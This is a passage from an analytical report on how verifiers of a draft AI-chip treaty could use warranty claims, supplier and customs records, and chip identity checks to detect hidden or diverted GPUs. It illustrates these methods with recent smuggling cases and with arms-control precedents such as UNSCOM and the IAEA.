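| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions caused by GPU memory or computation | About 3 | *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* |
| Delta, 608 H100s | Replacements | 0.8 | Cui and colleagues |
| Delta, 448 A100s | Replacements | 0.4 | Cui and colleagues |

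Only the last two rows measure r, and they are based on six replaced chips. Two of those were H100s, so the true H100 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year. H100s in Delta may also fail less often than those in a company's training cluster, because Delta is a university system whose GPUs were busy about half the time or less, and its H100s are part of a combined processor that Nvidia calls a superchip. If the true rate were 0.8% and the verifier assumed 3%, an honest operator with 10,000 chips would make about 80 claims and seem to have only about 2,700 chips. An operator that declared 10,000 chips could hide 27,500 more before its claims reached the expected 300.

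The rate also changes with a fleet's age. The two Delta rows exclude a testing period in which staff replaced hardware and errors were almost ten times as frequent. The operator of a new cluster probably returns an unusually large number of chips in the first months, so a verifier who applied the long-term rate would suspect that the operator had undeclared chips.

Faults also vary greatly between sites. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors*, compared 10,693 GPUs of the A100's generation in three supercomputers, including Delta. The rate of uncorrectable memory errors was more than 2,500 times higher at one site than at another. Replacement rates probably vary much less, because fewer than 0.53% of the GPUs at any site had such an error. But even a twofold difference in replacement rates between sites would far exceed the 20% uncertainty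 assumed above.

The errors also came in bursts, with more than 39,000 on a single day at one site. Neither bursts of failures nor recalls fit the Poisson assumption. Titan's records include mass replacements due to a manufacturer's defect, which researchers usually exclude when they study normal failures. If a vendor recalled 10% of the boards in the 10,000-chip fleet, it would log 1,000 extra returns, and the formula would give a stock of about 43,000. The verifier would need the vendor to mark which returns came from a recall.

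Operators and vendors have better data than they publish. Meta tracks a "hardware-swap rate" for its Nvidia and AMD chips, separately from the rate of training failures, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). An agreement could require large operators to report this rate. The verifier could also calculate r × c itself at sites where inspectors have counted the chips, by dividing claims by chip-years in service. To get within 5%, it would need about 400 claims, or about 13,000 chip-years at a 3% rate and 110,000 at the rate for Delta's A100s.

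### Failures without claims, and claims without failures

The claim share, c, is harder to measure than the failure rate, because a vendor doesn't hear about the failures that customers keep to themselves. Wang, Ye and colleagues, in *Analysis of Field Return Data With Failed-But-Not-Reported Events*, show why claims alone can't provide it. If customers report a constant fraction c of failures, then

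G(t) = c × F(t)

where F(t) is the share of products that have failed by age t and G(t) is the share with a claim by that age. The vendor sees only G. If 0.9% of chips have a claim after a year, perhaps 0.9% failed and the operator reported them all, or perhaps 3% failed and the operator reported 30% of them.

Wang and colleagues solve this by following a random sample of products closely enough to record every failure, then dividing G by F. Suppose a vendor receives claims for 90 of 10,000 chips, while inspectors follow another 1,000 chips and see 30 fail. The claim share is then 0.9% divided by 3%, or 30%. Because the sample contains so few failures, the estimate has an uncertainty of about 20%, as in the earlier example.

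This solution depends on a representative sample. Inspectors can only follow chips they know about, and an operator that hides chips could report every failure at its declared sites and none at the hidden ones. The sample can therefore show how many claims to expect from the declared chips, but not whether the hidden ones would produce any.

Even honest customers may report a smaller share of failures as their products get older. Wang and colleagues model the share reported at age t as r₀ × exp(−(at)^b), where r₀ is the initial share and a and b control how it falls. In one example they plot (r₀ = 0.9, a = 0.3, b = 1), the share falls from 90% to 37% after three years. They expect customers to report more failures when a product is expensive, so the drop may be small for AI chips. But an operator about to replace its old chips has less reason to repair them.

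Customers may also delay claims until the warranty is about to expire. Wu describes car owners who do this with minor faults, which could make several years of failures look as if they happened in one. An operator with a three-year support term might do the same with chips that still work but produce occasional errors.

Some claims are also for products that haven't failed. *Warranty Claim Analysis Considering Human Factors* (Wu, 2011) suggests that misuse and other human factors might cause more than 10% of claims, and cites evidence that "no fault found" cases can be as high as 50% of reported failures in electronics. If half of the claims were for working chips, c in the formula would be 2, so 300 real failures would produce 600 claims, and the implied stock would be 20,000 instead of 10,000. The proportion should be lower for data-centre GPUs, because Nvidia asks for diagnostic results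 before it approves a return. A constant proportion also wouldn't bias the estimate if the verifier had measured r × c from real claims, since the measurement would already include it.

### The chance that hidden chips produce a claim

With these uncertainties, inspectors can't detect a moderate number of hidden chips from the total number of claims. If there were 500 hidden chips on top of the declared 10,000, they would add about 15 claims to the expected 300, which is less than the counting noise.

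Individual claims are more useful. If each claim has a serial number, or at least a customer and an address, the verifier can check whether any claim is for a chip that no one has declared, and one is enough to start an investigation. The Poisson distribution gives the chance that a hidden stock of H chips produces at least one claim:

1 − exp(−H × r × c × t)

If 500 hidden chips have a 3% annual failure rate and the operator reports every failure, we would expect 15 claims in a year, and the chance of at least one is almost 100%. If the operator reports only one failure in a hundred, that chance falls to about 14%. The table gives the chance over one year for other cases, including a failure rate of 0.4%, which is close to that of Delta's A100s.

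| Hidden chips | r = 3%, c = 1 | r = 0.4%, c = 1 | r = 3%, c = 0.1 | r = 3%, c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 40% | 7% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 500 | Almost 100% | 86% | 78% | 14% |
| 5,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 78% |

The smallest cluster that the draft treaty covers is 17 H100s. At a 3% annual failure rate, a hidden cluster of that size has a 40% chance of producing at least one warranty claim in the first year, so a verifier would probably miss it. Over a three-year support term, the chance rises to 78%. Even if the operator reports every failure, a 95% chance of at least one claim in a year requires about 100 hidden chips at the 3% rate, or about 820 at the rate for Delta's A100s.

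These chances are somewhat too high if failures come in batches, because the same number of failures is then spread over fewer occasions. They are also too high if the verifier cannot tell that a claim comes from a hidden chip. An operator could return the failed chip through a declared site's account. If the vendor logged the serial number, the verifier would see that the chip was never in that site's register, but if the vendor logged only a total, the verifier could not tell the claim from any other.

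### Which errors each method finds

The methods find different errors in a declaration:

| Error in the declaration | Comparing serial numbers | Estimating stock from claims |
|---|---|---|
| The operator didn't update the register after repairs | Finds it, and the return log explains it | Misses it, because the number of chips is unchanged |
| The operator left out chips it bought from the vendor | Finds each chip | Finds it only if the hidden stock is very large |
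| The operator invented entries | Finds each false serial number | Finds it only if a large part of the register is false |
| The operator reported working chips as failed and kept them | Finds it if the vendor logs which chips come back | May show extra claims, but can't tell them from ordinary failures |
| The operator bought chips through another company | Finds it only if the verifier compares all the vendor's sales with every register | Misses it if the claims go through the other company |
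| The operator sold chips but left them in the register | Misses it | Misses it unless the operator sold a large part of its stock |

A verifier with serial numbers would gain little from the total number of claims. A verifier without them could use a surprising total to choose which operators to question, but it couldn't treat the implied stock as evidence of a violation without a much better estimate of r × c than the published studies provide.

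Better vendor records might not fix the problem in the last row of the table. When an operator secretly sells a chip, the vendor's list and the register still agree, since both name the first owner. The buyer might reveal the sale by asking for a repair, but is not entitled to one under Nvidia's DGX terms. The verifier would have to send inspectors to read the serial numbers at the declared site. If 50 of the site's 1,000 chips were gone, inspectors who checked 60 entries at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

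## What supplier records have shown in earlier cases

In November 2026 a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H100, turned up in a Shanghai data centre. Its builder had shipped it to a customer in another country about a year earlier. Journalists and the builder traced the rack's serial number to its first buyer. They were not checking a declaration, because no register of AI chips existed.

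### A Blackwell rack in Shanghai

The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report, describes how a GB300 NVL72 rack came to light at a data centre in China. The rack combines 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which exporters have always needed a US licence to send to China. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao pledged the rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, and documents submitted to Chinese regulators in November 2026 gave its serial number. The data centre had ties to Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US investigation over suspected chip smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bloomberg had no evidence that it had sent Nvidia hardware to the site.

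Bloomberg entered the serial number in a public warranty database, which listed Gigabyte as the manufacturer and gave a model name that matched Gigabyte's version of the rack. Bloomberg then asked Gigabyte who had bought the rack, and when. Gigabyte declined to answer, citing company policy, so Bloomberg's 27 November story identified Gigabyte as the manufacturer but did not identify the buyer.

Three days later, Gigabyte said it had traced the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Gigabyte did not name the customer and said it didn't know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. It believed it had later sent the same customer smaller shipments. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*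 adds that the rack left Gigabyte as a sample unit, with export permits and a signed agreement against diversion, and that Gigabyte had asked the customer to explain.

Each set of records answered a different question:

| Record | What it revealed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Loan documents in Shanghai | The serial number and the company that pledged the rack | The first buyer |
| Public warranty database | The manufacturer and model | The buyer and the location |
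| Gigabyte's shipping records | The first customer, whom Gigabyte has not named, and the approximate date | The route to Shanghai |
| The Malaysian customer's records | Nothing in public so far | Where the rack went next |

Gigabyte said the match was to shipments and mentioned no warranty registration, support contract or repair. The trace therefore supports the value of sales and shipping records, but is only weak evidence for the value of service records. Bloomberg used the warranty database to find out which of the many server builders to ask, but the database identified the product, much as AMD's lookup does, and not the customer.

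The trace also came late. Gigabyte checked the serial number about a year after it shipped the rack, and only because a borrower had written the number down and a journalist had read it. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) notes that serial numbers often help establish a machine's destination only after the fact. Gigabyte said on 30 November that neither US officials nor Taiwanese prosecutors had contacted it.

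A declaration could have led to an earlier discovery. Under the draft treaty, 72 Blackwell chips would be well over the size limit, so Malaysia would have had to list the rack at its next 90-day update. If the rack arrived before the end of 2025, it should have been in the register by about the end of March 2026. A verifier with Gigabyte's shipping list could then have noticed that the rack's serial number was missing from the register, some seven months before the loan documents appeared. The customer could still have avoided detection by declaring a rack that it no longer had. An inspector would have had to visit and ask to see it, though a missing rack is easier to notice than a missing chip.

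Gigabyte's warranty files might have contained an earlier warning. The warranty on equipment that needs on-site installation starts only once the system is running at the site. If that rule applied to this rack, which is uncertain for a sample unit, the file should record either an installation in Malaysia or a warranty that had not started months after delivery. An unstarted warranty would have been a reason to call the customer. Gigabyte has not said what the file contains.

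### Servers without serial numbers

Another company at the same data centre, Shanghai Kezhan, disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips. The documents gave model names that began with a Gigabyte prefix but no serial numbers, which made the servers harder to trace. A verifier who received such a declaration could count the servers but couldn't ask Gigabyte about any particular one.

An earlier batch of servers produced a similarly uneven result. Nairametrics' *Jensen Huang scandal* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg investigation, reports that a unit of Shanghai Longteng pledged 193 servers as collateral in January 2025 and valued them at 485 million yuan ($73 million). The batch had three makers:

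| Maker | Servers | Chips | First buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell | 22 | H800, a version of the H100 that Washington restricted from sale to China in 2023 | Aperia, a Singapore cloud company, according to a person familiar with the sale |
| Supermicro | 52 | H100 or H200 | Not public |
| Gigabyte | 119 | Not stated in the filings | Not public |

Reporters could name a first buyer for 22 of the 193 servers, or about 11%. They could identify those buyers because a source familiar with Dell's sale checked the serial numbers, according to BusinessToday's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*. Supermicro said it had sold its servers in compliance with US export rules, which suggests it could look them up too. A verifier with a right to ask the vendors would probably have identified buyers for more than 11% of the servers, since the reporters mainly lacked the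 vendors' cooperation.

Dell told Bloomberg that it had stopped all sales and support to Aperia in February 2025 because of concerns about diversion. Aperia denies wrongdoing. The 22 servers had already served as collateral in Shanghai before the cutoff, so if Dell still had them under support in January, its files presumably listed a Singapore customer for machines in China. A repair request for one of them might have revealed the move before the loan filings did, but no report says whether anyone made one.

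Withdrawing support punishes a suspected diverter, but it also ends the vendor's service record for the machines. Nvidia says it does not service diverted systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026). A verifier would therefore want vendors to log the service requests they refuse, with the serial number and the caller's location.

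Loan documents give a limited view of what a site contains, because they cover only hardware pledged as collateral. By 2 December the count of pledged servers had risen to nearly 400 at three companies in Shanghai, Inner Mongolia and Anhui province, according to the New York Times investigation in The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). The number of unpledged servers at those companies is unknown.

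Customs records can fill some of the gap. Bloomberg found that Shanghai Kezhan received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia in May 2025. The paperwork described the goods as "storage chassis" but gave the product code for computing servers. The shipment contained about 42 units at $264,108 each, a price that fits servers with Nvidia's H100-generation chips much better than storage equipment. A verifier can use a customs record like this to decide which company to question, though the price alone doesn't prove what was in the boxes.

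Nvidia's own records would probably not have identified any of these buyers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation of Alice Huang), admitted to a US Senate committee on 3 December that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. BusinessToday's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that he said the diversion was probably happening at "our customer's customer's customer". For the rack in Shanghai, Nvidia's records would presumably have led to Gigabyte, and Gigabyte's to Malaysia. Three days before the hearing, Malaysia's trade minister had urged Nvidia to name its buyers there.

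### Purchases too large for the stated use

Supplier records can also expose a false declaration without identifying individual items. UN weapons inspectors used them this way in Iraq in the 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to declare its weapons programmes to the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), and it admitted only to some defensive research on biological agents. The inspectors asked foreign suppliers and their governments what Iraq had bought. Iraq's purchases included growth media, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use it to diagnose infections, but a weapons programme can also use it to grow anthrax.

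Iraq imported about 39 tonnes of bacterial growth medium in the late 1980s. Its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the imports would have lasted them nearly two centuries, although the material keeps for only a few years. Some of it came in large drums, while diagnostic laboratories normally buy small packets. Iraq blamed a purchasing mistake by its health ministry and said that rioters had destroyed much of the stock after the war. In April 1995, UNSCOM told the Security Council that it could not account for about 17 tonnes. On 1 July that year, Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin for an offensive programme. In August, after a senior official defected, it admitted that it had filled weapons with them.

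The inspectors compared a reliable total from abroad with a generous estimate of legitimate use, so they didn't need to locate each drum. Iraq's imports were about 200 times its annual need, a gap too large to explain innocently even if the estimate of hospital use had been wrong by a factor of two. The warranty-claim estimates in the previous section don't allow this kind of comparison because their uncertainty is as large as the discrepancies they are meant to detect.

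The closest parallel for AI chips is the case of OBON, a Thai company. US prosecutors allege that people associated with Supermicro used a front company in Southeast Asia to send servers to China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* names the buyer as OBON and puts the sales at about $2.5 billion. Officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity needed to run the servers.

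A rough calculation supports the officials' figure. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, $2.5 billion buys about 80,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart assume that 5,000 chips need 6 megawatts, so 80,000 would need 96 megawatts. All the AI data centres running in Thailand have a combined capacity of only a few hundred megawatts.

The alleged smugglers are also accused of preparing for an inspection of the serial numbers by moving labels from real servers onto thousands of dummies in a warehouse. An inspector who compared those labels with the vendor's list would have found a perfect match, but comparing purchases with electricity supply would still have raised suspicion.

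Nvidia rejects the criticism. It told Bloomberg that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is not a red flag, and that companies use servers to raise money for data-centre space. Companies do order hardware before they have a building for it, so purchases that exceed capacity justify questions but not an accusation. The verifier could ask where the servers were stored, then switch on a random sample to detect dummies.

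That question is easier to settle for chips than it was for growth media, because bacteria consume growth media and a chip is still there after use. Iraq could claim to have used or lost the missing tonnes, and inspectors had little to examine. Governments later treated the unexplained quantities as a sign of weapons still in storage, but the US-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded that the country had probably destroyed its stocks of biological agent in 1991. Supplier records had shown that Iraq's declaration was false, but not what Iraq still had. A chip verifier that found 3,000 unexplained purchases would be in the same position until it located the chips.

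UNSCOM also had advantages that a chip verifier might lack. Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, the Security Council had ordered it to cooperate, and its suppliers were foreign companies with less reason to protect the government than a domestic vendor would have.

### When exporters and importers both report

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began collecting supplier information routinely after it failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme before the Gulf War. In 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives the agency wider rights in each state that brings one into force. Under Article 2, a state must report its exports of listed equipment and materials, such as parts for enrichment centrifuges, including the identity and quantity of the items, the export date, and their intended place of use in the receiving country. States file these reports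 within 60 days of the end of each quarter.

The importing state has to confirm the exporter's information only if the IAEA asks, and it then has 60 days to reply. This limits paperwork, since the state doesn't routinely file a matching report. It still can't safely leave an item out, because it doesn't know which exports the agency will ask about.

A chip agreement could copy the IAEA's scheme almost unchanged, with server builders reporting shipments through their governments. If Gigabyte's government had been a party, the Blackwell rack would have been on file as an export to Malaysia by about March 2026. But "intended use" is what the exporter believes at the time of the sale. The rack had a Malaysian buyer, permits and a written promise, and the report would have repeated all three. The IAEA's scheme also doesn't require serial numbers, an omission that matters more for one of several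 million similar chips than for a specialised centrifuge part.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, member states declare each year their total imports and exports of certain chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, broken down by country. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then compares the exporter's figure with the importer's. If the two differ by more than the reporting threshold for that chemical, the OPCW treats it as a discrepancy and asks the states to resolve it. Discrepancies have been a persistent problem, and most have had mundane causes.

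Triethanolamine is an ingredient in cosmetics and cement that can also be used to make a type of mustard gas. Suppose a company ships 100 tonnes of it on 28 December and the ship arrives in January. The exporting country counts the shipment in the first year and the importing country counts it in the second, so their figures disagree by 100 tonnes in both years, although nothing is missing. The discrepancy threshold for this chemical is 30 tonnes, so the OPCW would have two discrepancies to resolve.

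Other mismatches arise because goods pass through a free port or a third country, because one government counts a diluted mixture and the other does not, or because a company fails to report. In 2008 the convention's member states adopted guidelines that define imports and exports by the physical movement of the chemical across a border and exclude goods in transit. A similar definition would be worth settling early for AI chips, which may be bought in one country, stored in a second and installed in a data centre in a third.

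Serial numbers would solve much of the remaining problem. A server that leaves Taiwan in December and reaches Malaysia in January has the same number in both declarations, so a verifier can match the entries even though they fall in different years. Chemical inspectors have to reconcile bulk totals, in which a late shipment looks the same as a stolen one.

### Refused orders and automatic status messages

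Some supplier information concerns enquiries that did not lead to a sale. After investigators uncovered the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology, the IAEA began asking companies about suspicious enquiries, on a voluntary and strictly confidential basis. A manufacturer of vacuum pumps might report that an unknown trading firm had asked for a model suited to enrichment plants and would not name the user. One enquiry proves little, but the agency can compare reports from several countries and find the same buyer behind them.

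Refused repairs could serve the same purpose for AI chips. The holder of a diverted server is not entitled to repairs, but may still contact the builder or a repair shop when a GPU fails, and has to describe the machine to get help. A vendor that closes the case without recording these details loses the information. Checking refused repairs would work best against careless buyers, since an experienced smuggler would use spare parts or an independent workshop.

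A case from 2011 shows that a vendor's support systems can contain evidence of diversion that the vendor doesn't use. Blue Coat Systems, an American maker of appliances that filter internet traffic, shipped 14 of them to a distributor in Dubai, believing they were for the Iraqi government. At least 13 ended up in Syria, which was under US sanctions. Activists exposed the equipment by publishing its logs. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the appliances had been sending automatic status messages back to Blue Coat. The company said it didn't monitor where such messages came from.

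These messages were not warranty claims, but they also relied on a vendor's connection to an installed product, and they could have revealed the move without anyone filing a loan document or a complaint. Many data-centre machines can send similar reports to their makers when a part fails. A verifier could ask vendors to compare where those reports come from with the customer's registered address, although an operator could hide a machine's location by disconnecting it or routing its traffic through another country.

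## Chips the records miss and entries that are wrong

A verifier can find a chip in a vendor's service files only if its holder still deals with the vendor. Many holders don't, because they aren't entitled to repairs, don't need the vendor's help with them, or designed the chips themselves. No study appears to have measured the fraction of AI chip failures that operators report (the claim share), but there is some evidence about how many chips never produce a claim.

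### Diverted chips

Nvidia says it doesn't service diverted systems, and US export rules bar vendors from doing so knowingly. So a chip stops producing service entries once it is diverted, though its first buyer's name may stay on file for years. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 to 1 million H100s were smuggled to China alone. In its press release on the Supermicro case, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the Department of Justice alleges that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. That would be roughly 16,000 chips at H100 prices.

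These chips still break, and other firms repair them. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese firms specialised in repairing Nvidia's AI chips, and that one of them handled up to 500 a month. At the illustrative 2% failure rate used earlier, 6,000 repairs a year would imply that this firm alone served a stock of 300,000 chips. The true number could be much lower, because heavily used chips may fail more often and some of these may have been A100s that Chinese firms bought before the US restricted their export in 2022. A verifier would need China's help to see the firm's records.

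### Old, used and stored chips

Expired support may leave more chips out of the records than smuggling does. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023. If their buyers received three years of support, as DGX buyers do, and didn't renew it, all of that support would run out by the end of 2026. Many buyers will renew, but some owners of ageing machines may prefer to run them without support until they fail.

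Second-hand buyers often have no support to renew, because Nvidia ends DGX service when a system is resold. Its warranty for the DGX Spark, a small desktop system, also covers only the original owner. There seems to be no public count of the data-centre GPUs resold each year.

Chips in storage don't wear out, so they produce almost no claims. When Nvidia tried in 2025 to locate the hardware it had sold to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation, it couldn't find about 50,000 chips, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*, a Bloomberg report. Nvidia later said it had found the missing hardware in separate warehouses, but it declined to say how many servers it saw or when they would be installed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If those chips had been running at a declared site, about 1,000 would have failed in a year at a 2% rate.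 They would produce no claims if they were in boxes or if someone had smuggled them to China, so a verifier couldn't tell from the service files which had happened.

### Operators that need no vendor

The largest buyers can do most repairs themselves, because they can keep spares and have their own technicians swap faulty boards. Omdia, a market-research firm, estimated that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google together bought more than a million of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and its relatives) in 2024. Companies of this size still have a good reason to return a $30,000 board under warranty, but they may send boards back in batches, months after the failures. They may also reuse parts from other machines, as Titan's staff did. None of them publishes how many boards it returns.

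An operator that hides chips can also avoid warranty claims at little cost. If it hides 5,000 chips and 2% fail each year, it loses about 300 over three years. Buying 300 spares at the start would add about $9 million to a purchase of about $156 million, and the hidden site would never have to contact the vendor. The operator could instead skip the spares and accept a cluster that is 6% smaller after three years.

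Chips that operators design for their own use don't appear in another company's service records. Google designs its TPUs (tensor processing units), pays other firms to manufacture them and installs most of them in its own data centres. It presumably logs repairs carefully, but those logs come from the same party as the declaration, so they aren't an independent check. There are a lot of these chips. In October 2025 Anthropic, an AI developer, said it planned to use up to a million TPUs, and Amazon said it had nearly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips running in one project. The suppliers have the outside records for these chips. TSMC knows how many processors it delivered, and the memory makers know how many memory stacks they sold.

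### Where the claim share is lowest

Put together, these groups mean that operators report the fewest failures for the chips a verifier most wants to find. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and 2% of each group fail in a year:

| Group | Chips | Failures | Share reported | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under support | 80,000 | 1,600 | 90% | 1,440 |
| Out of warranty | 10,000 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
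| Smuggled | 10,000 | 200 | 0% | 0 |

The vendor receives 1,460 claims for 2,000 failures, an overall claim share of 73%. None of those claims come from the smuggled chips, so the vendor would receive the same 1,460 if they didn't exist. Measuring the claim share at declared sites more precisely wouldn't help detect the smuggled chips.

### Silence as a signal

The vendor knows how many chips it sold to each direct customer, so it can notice when a customer that should be making claims isn't. If a customer has 10,000 chips, 2% fail each year and it reports half of the failures, the vendor should expect 100 claims a year and would almost never see zero by chance. Even with the 0.4% failure rate of Delta's A100s and only 10% of failures reported, it should expect four claims, and the chance of none is about 2%. With 1,000 chips and the same pessimistic figures, the chance of none is about 67%,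 so a lack of claims from a small customer is very weak evidence that something is wrong.

The "Know Your Customer" guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, already lists a customer who declines routine installation, training or maintenance as a warning sign for exporters. That guidance covers what a customer turns down when it buys, and a verifier would extend it to what the customer fails to ask for later. The sign is also more useful for some vendors than others. Buyers of Nvidia's larger DGX systems, for example, have to pay for installation, so they can't decline it.

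A check for customers who report no failures might have flagged Company-1, the indictment's name for the alleged front company in the Supermicro case. Company-1 bought the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s. If it had installed them and run them for half a year on average, a failure rate of 0.8% per year, as on Delta's H100s, would have meant about 320 failures. The dummy servers in its warehouse could not have produced any. The Department of Justice's account doesn't mention repair requests, so it is unclear whether Company-1 ever contacted Supermicro's service desk.

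An honest customer can also make no returns, if its chips are still in boxes or it does its own repairs. A diverter can still make returns by sending failed parts back through the front company. So a verifier could use a lack of returns to decide whom to visit, but it would need the visit to learn anything definite. The check is most useful against an operator that sells its chips and leaves them in the register, a case that comparing serial numbers misses completely. Even then, the check would probably miss a sale of a tenth of the stock.

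### Clerical errors

Existing entries can be wrong, most often because someone made a mistake. If a clerk mistypes one digit of a serial number, the real number on the vendor's list looks like an undeclared chip, and the mistyped number in the register looks like an invented entry. In a register of 100,000 chips with an illustrative error rate of 0.5%, 500 chips would seem to be hidden and 500 entries would seem to be false.

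Software can repair most mistyped serial numbers by pairing each one with an unmatched number that differs by a digit or two. A chip that the operator left out has no such near match. The method is weaker if the vendor numbers its products in sequence, because a mistyped number may then belong to another chip in the same delivery, which the register would list twice. Operators can avoid the problem by copying serial numbers from the machines electronically.

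### Warranty fraud

Some people claim repairs on products they don't own. In one US case, a man pleaded guilty to taking several million dollars' worth of replacement equipment from the networking hardware maker Cisco and other companies. He had obtained the serial numbers of products under warranty and reported that the products were faulty. In another, a student in Oregon sent Apple about 3,000 counterfeit iPhones that appeared to be under warranty, and Apple replaced about half of them with genuine phones.

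Nobody seems to have been prosecuted for this kind of fraud over AI chips, and Nvidia makes it harder by confirming the entitlement and asking for diagnostic files before replacing a chip. But one H100 is worth as much as several dozen phones. If the fraud succeeded, the vendor's log would list the real owner's chip as failed when it was still working in the owner's data centre, and would list the replacement under the owner's name when the fraudster had it. A verifier that trusted the log would suspect the victim of hiding the replacement.

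If someone returns a counterfeit with a genuine chip's serial number, the log correctly shows that the vendor received a part with that number, but the genuine chip may still be running somewhere. Only the vendor's workshop could detect the counterfeit, by examining the part.

### A false customer in the United States

Deliberate deception can leave the serial numbers in the vendor's files correct while making the rest of the entry false. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang directed executives of Company-1 to order servers for buyers in China and helped prepare documents that named Company-1 as the user. Supermicro could therefore have recorded every machine it shipped to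 Company-1 correctly but listed the wrong user for each one.

Prosecutors also say the group tried to deceive inspectors twice with dummy servers. It allegedly showed them to Supermicro's auditors in August 2025 and reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, dates that inspection to December 2025 and adds that Sun allegedly made false statements to the department's officer.

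On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. He will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang has not appeared in court. The allegations against both remain unproven. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme.

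### A false data centre in Taiwan

A much smaller case in Taiwan shows how a vendor's own site visit can go wrong. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged a group that included an Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees with offences such as forgery and breach of trust. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports nine defendants, while the Taiwanese news site UDN reports eight. Supermicro had sold 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to a local infrastructure provider. Prosecutors say 74 of them reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The other 56 never left Taiwan.

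According to the prosecutors' document, a customer that buys more than eight high-end AI servers must accept an on-site check by company staff. Eight servers normally hold 64 chips, so a purchase can be four times the draft treaty's limit without requiring a visit. This purchase required one, and Nvidia and Supermicro both sent people to the data centre in September 2025. UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿* reports prosecutors' claims that the provider had used a price quotation in place of a lease and that the space it was renting was too small for 130 servers. The Nvidia manager allegedly knew this, hid it from Nvidia's own checkers and pressed the company to approve the sale before the review was complete.

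The manager denies the charges. UDN's *走私高階伺服器轉賣大陸案開庭 輝達經理喊冤* reports that he told the court in October that the approval followed a procedure and that much of it was not up to him alone. Nvidia says it investigated and found no sign that he knew of the diversion. A project manager at the data centre, who also denies wrongdoing, compared his company's role to a landlord's and said that customers in the industry commonly move servers. If that is true, it is a problem for any register that lists chips by address. The case was still before the district court in mid-November.

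### Which checks expose which errors

A verifier could read the serial number stored in the device instead of the one on the label, as administrators already do with nvidia-smi. A dummy server has no stored number to read. Checking real machines takes some preparation because they must be switched on, and an eight-GPU server can draw about 10 kilowatts, which few warehouses can spare. The inspector should also use the verifier's own software, since an operator could alter its copy to report false numbers. A determined cheat might be able to change the stored number too.

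A cryptographic device identity is harder to fake than a serial number. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip and publishes a signed certificate for the matching public key. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against the certificate. Someone who copies a serial number onto another chip can't copy the key, and an old signature is useless because the random number changes each time. Nvidia builds such a key into the H100. The inspector should first disconnect the server from any network, because a connected server could forward the random number to a real chip in another country and return that chip's signature.

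A chip that has failed completely can't sign a challenge, so the inspector can't use its key to identify the dead boards that an operator keeps under a media retention service. But if a chip that the vendor logged as failed and scrapped later signs a challenge in someone's data centre, the inspector knows the log is wrong.

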